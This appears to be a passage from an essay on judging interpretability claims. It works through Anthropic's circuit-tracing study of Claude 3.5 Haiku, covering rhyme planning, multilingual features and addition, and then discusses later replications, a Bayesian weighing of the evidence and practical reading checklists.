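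A large conference could find out with a trial like the one in health news. It would ask a random half of the authors to complete the checklist, and coders who didn't know which authors had been asked would compare the abstracts. Suppose the checklist reduced the share of claims worded more strongly than their evidence supports from 54%, roughly the rate in Joshi and colleagues' audit, to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the trial would need about 210 papers in each half, with one claim from each. The organisers should expect some authors in the control group to use the checklist anyway, just as many press offices were cautious without being asked.

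### Cost, delay and box-ticking

Checking wording takes time. Sumner and colleagues needed three to four hours to code each press release with its article and news stories. Language models can do a rougher version cheaply. Joshi and colleagues estimate that their 1,468 classifications by eight models cost about $139, or less than ten cents each. The models often disagreed about the strength of a claim, so they can flag sentences for an editor but shouldn't decide which ones to change. Companies that train models like Claude or Gemini can still afford to have someone compare a summary post with its paper.

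A better objection is that review causes delay. A safety team may need a new method while the current models are still in use, and waiting for a registered report could make the result useless. But some forms of review are faster. Anthropic's exchange with Dehaene and Naccache took only a few weeks.

Authors can also fill in a form without thinking, and might copy "we assume that patching doesn't activate other circuits" into every paper without ever testing it. Lin and Liu anticipate this and want referees to distinguish real assumptions and tests from routine ones, but they also provide templates for authors to copy, which may encourage the habit. Authors could also avoid the rule by dropping causal language. That would be good if they had no causal evidence, but some might have it and drop the language just to avoid the paperwork, which would be a loss.

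Some researchers fear that such rules would discourage people from sharing early results. Joshi and colleagues say their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploratory work or make publication harder. It needn't do either, because an author can still publish a rough result the same day and label it as rough. Heavier review makes more sense when a company wants to announce a discovery to the public or use a method as evidence that a model is safe.

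## A full assessment of one release, with numbers

On 27 March 2025 Anthropic published two papers about the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight commercial model, with a summary post, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. The release is worth assessing in full because it contains striking experiments, openly reported figures on failure and some bold claims, and other researchers have had more than a year to test it. One of the bold claims is that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead" and write to get there.

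### A stand-in for the model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method. In a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and blocks of neurons called MLPs process the information at each token. Single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but it predicts what the MLPs will output instead of rewriting activations. A feature at one layer can contribute to the prediction for that layer and all later ones:

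predicted output at layer L = sum of the contributions from features at layers 1 to L

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For a smaller, 18-layer research model, the replacement's top prediction for the next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate the score.

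To study one prompt, the researchers keep the original model's attention fixed and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. This guarantees exactly the same output as the original, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If a feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to the next feature is 0.5, it adds 2 to that feature's input. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows between features, input tokens, error corrections and possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand and name the groups.

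The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by suppressing or adding features in that model. Some of these tests are nearly certain to succeed, as Ameisen and colleagues themselves point out. If the graph has an arrow from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B, because the test uses the same weights as the graph. Changes in the model's answer are much better evidence.

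### Rhymes, languages and sums

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

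When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also added a "green" feature from another poem, it wrote one ending in "green". Steering at other tokens had no effect. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" earlier in the line, and suppressing them changed the earlier wording too. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word 70% of the time. One of the eight lines they show as successes ends in "hare", so they may have counted successes a little too leniently.

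These interventions justify causal wording, and "plan" is a fair verb for this prompt because the model picked a target and wrote towards it. But the post's sentence is too broad. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They say that either the transcoder missed the features or the model doesn't always plan. The post omits this result, and "sometimes plans" would have been accurate. "Many words" is also generous, since "rabbit" is the seventh word of its line.

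They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 were important enough to stay in all three pruned graphs. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. The replacement required six times the features' normal activation. In a broader test on translated paragraphs, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

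This is good evidence that Haiku reuses concepts across these languages. Three languages are too few to support the post's suggestion of a "universal 'language of thought'", and the paper adds that English is in some respects the default. Willison's blog note on the release, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, is closer to the evidence in describing the result as "hinting at an intriguing level of generalization".

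For 36 + 59, one group of features gives a rough sum near 92, another computes the final digit, 5, from 6 and 9, and together they produce 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91. They report both results and warn against reading too much into the first.

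The feature for adding 6 and 9 also helped the model predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The result also had independent support, because other groups had already found similar mixtures of arithmetic shortcuts using different methods.

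The question about the capital of the state containing Dallas also comes from this release. Anthropic writes in the post that the model combines facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". In the paper, the model uses both a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that links "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so "as well as" would have been more accurate than "rather than".

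### How much the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published examples success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions, which left less room to adjust the explanation afterwards.

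The transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The missing part may contain the crucial step, so this figure doesn't mean that the method explains the other 78% of the model's reasoning. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, only 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input. The rest began at error corrections, which nobody can interpret.

The graphs also don't explain why attention moves information where it does. For example, the model answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, where the options were (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph showed that a feature had marked B as the right answer, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

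Anthropic acknowledges in the post that the method captures only a fraction of the computation and that understanding a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours. Yet IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* says researchers are watching these processes "unfold in real time". The same article quotes Ameisen as saying "there's still much we can't see", and it says Claude "often" picks rhymes in advance, which is more careful than Anthropic's "will". *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (Waters, 2025) promises a "rare glimpse" of hidden reasoning, which is roughly accurate.

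Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating the method's readiness for safety audits, because it could easily miss the computation that matters. They call it a stepping stone and doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term tool. When Anthropic released code for the method two months later, it wrote that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

### What happened on other models

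The later tests of the rhyme result all use open-weight models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen was a lead author of the original method paper, so the study isn't fully independent. Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning, in which an internal representation causes a particular later word, from backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words leading up to that word.

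The simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an accountant", a model must choose "an" before "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got over 80% of the "an" cases right. Suppressing the features for the planned word made performance on these cases worse. Amplifying them fivefold fixed many of the failures, whereas amplifying random features didn't help.

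The results were weaker for rhyming couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but even they seldom wrote towards it. Hanna and Ameisen therefore reproduced the first half of Anthropic's finding, that a model identifies a rhyme in advance, much better than the second, that it writes the line towards that rhyme.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes on Qwen, Gemma and Llama models detect information about the rhyme mainly at the end of the first line and on the newline, and that the newline signal emerges in larger models. These results show only an association, and the newline comes right after the word that sets the rhyme.

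The most thorough negative result is from *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), which tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering changed the rhyme only when applied just before the model had to write it. Random features also had their largest effects at that point, though much weaker ones, so an effect at a single position isn't enough to show planning.

Jacopin then steered at the newline and let the models write the whole line. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, and the rhyme at the end didn't follow it. The features may have been badly chosen, because Jacopin had to find them by a different method from Anthropic's. A further test avoids this problem by using no features. Jacopin replaced all of Gemma's activations at the newline with those from a poem that was identical except for the word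 that set the rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Jacopin rightly calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation, since these models are far smaller than Haiku and planning seems to increase with size. *What's the plan?* (2026) proposes a test that would help with larger models. Researchers steer a model towards a rhyme while it writes a line, then delete the last word and have the model fill it in again. If the model wrote the line to lead up to the rhyme, the remaining words should make it more likely to choose that rhyme again.

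There is much less evidence about planning in other kinds of writing. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that a test for locating a plan worked for rhymes in small models but couldn't be applied to code or cooking, because the transcoders had no suitable features. The models may still plan in those areas in ways the test can't detect.

### From evidence to confidence

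Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose that 90% of real features pass a test and 87% of random ones do too. These figures are borrowed from the average scores that Korznikov and colleagues reported for ordinary and nearly random SAEs. A reader thinks that a feature is as likely to be real as random, so the old odds are 1. The feature passes, and

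new odds = 1 × 0.90 / 0.87 ≈ 1.034

new probability = 1.034 / 2.034 ≈ 50.8%

The reader has learned almost nothing, even though 90% sounds impressive. Raising the reader's belief from 50% to 90% would take 65 independent passes.

Three claims about the circuit-tracing release show the same rule at work on stronger evidence:

1. On the carrot prompt, Haiku chose "rabbit" before starting the line and wrote towards it.
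2. Haiku generally plans ahead in this way, in ordinary writing as well as in rhymes.
3. Researchers can now read what a model thinks, meaning that this method gives a reliable account of the main steps for most prompts.

The numbers below are illustrative, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones. Suppose we start by giving each of the first two claims a 25% chance of being true, and the third a 10% chance.

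For the first claim, suppose that the rhyme results had a 60% chance of occurring if the model planned and a 3% chance if it didn't. The 3% allows for mislabelled features, or for steering that opened a route the model doesn't normally use. The likelihood ratio is 20. The later work on open models points both ways, so it gets a ratio of 1:

new odds = 1/3 × 20 × 1 ≈ 6.7, or 87%

The same results support the second claim much less, because a model that planned only its rhymes would produce them too. A ratio of 2 seems reasonable. The later work gets 0.75, mainly because even the larger Qwen models seldom wrote towards a rhyme:

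new odds = 1/3 × 2 × 0.75 = 0.5, or 33%

For the third claim, the successful case studies get a ratio of 2. But if the method worked for most prompts, its inventors would be very unlikely to report success on only a quarter of them. With a 5% chance of such a report if the claim is true and 50% if it is false, the ratio is 0.1:

new odds = 1/9 × 2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.022, or 2%

A conclusion that depends on one particular choice of ratio isn't worth much, so the table varies the combined ratio for each claim.

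| Claim | Starting belief | Low ratio | Middle ratio | High ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku chose this rhyme ahead | 25% | 4 gives 57% | 20 gives 87% | 60 gives 95% |
| Haiku generally plans ahead | 25% | 0.7 gives 19% | 1.5 gives 33% | 4 gives 57% |
| Researchers can read what a model thinks | 10% | 0.05 gives 0.6% | 0.2 gives 2% | 1 gives 10% |

The first claim stays more likely than not across the row. It falls below 50% only for a reader who starts at 10% and uses the low ratio, which gives 31%. The second claim ends up on either side of 50%, so the evidence doesn't settle it. The third never rises above its starting point, and even a reader who began at 50% would finish at 17% with the middle ratio.

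These results also depend on counting the evidence correctly. The calculation above treats suppressing "rabbit", injecting "green", steering at different tokens and changing the word "like" as one piece of evidence for the first claim. The four experiments used the same prompt and transcoder, and largely the same features, so if those features don't mean what the researchers think, all four could mislead in the same way. Counted as four separate pieces with a ratio of 20 each, they would multiply to 160,000 and raise the belief from 25% to 99.998%.

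The test on 25 poems is somewhat more independent, but it used the same transcoder. Strictly, the reader should multiply by the ratio the second result has once the first is known, and this may be close to 1. News articles based on the same post add no evidence, however many there are.

### If you have ten minutes

1. Copy the claim word for word and underline its verb and any word such as "all", "generally" or "now".
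2. Find the matching sentence in the company's summary post, then the experiment in the paper. Write down the model, the task and the number of examples.
3. If the claim says that something inside the model causes or controls an output, look for an intervention. If there is only a probe or a correlation, change the verb to "predicts".
4. Search the paper for "limitations", "random", "baseline" and "selected". Find out how many cases the researchers tried and how they chose the ones they show.
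5. Search the web for the paper's title with "replication", and check which model the replicators used.
6. Rewrite the claim with what you found. If you can't fill in the model, the task and a number, don't repeat the claim as a finding.

For the rhymes, this might read: "In about half of the poems studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for possible rhymes active before it began the line. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting such a feature determined the last word 70% of the time."

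### If you have a day

1. Write down exactly what would make the claim true or false, and how likely you think it is, before you read further.
2. Read the method, the main experiment and the whole limitations section. List each experiment with its sample size, effect and control.
3. Put experiments that share a prompt, a dataset or a tool into one group, and count each group once.
4. Look for the simplest explanation that doesn't need the claim, and check whether any experiment rules it out. If the claim is that a method is useful, find its comparison with the cheapest alternative.
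5. Read the replications and the criticism, including the authors' replies. Note what each group repeated and whether its model was capable of the task.
6. Try it yourself if you can. For circuit tracing, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) links to a website where anyone can explore graphs for open-weight models. Readers who program can use the library *circuit-tracer* to make graphs and change features. Choose 20 prompts before you start, suppress a random feature as well as the interesting one, and record every result.
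7. Compare the paper's first and latest versions, and look through the team's later posts for corrections.
8. Give each group of evidence a likelihood ratio, then repeat the calculation with ratios several times higher and lower. Keep the conclusions that survive, and write down what result would change your mind.
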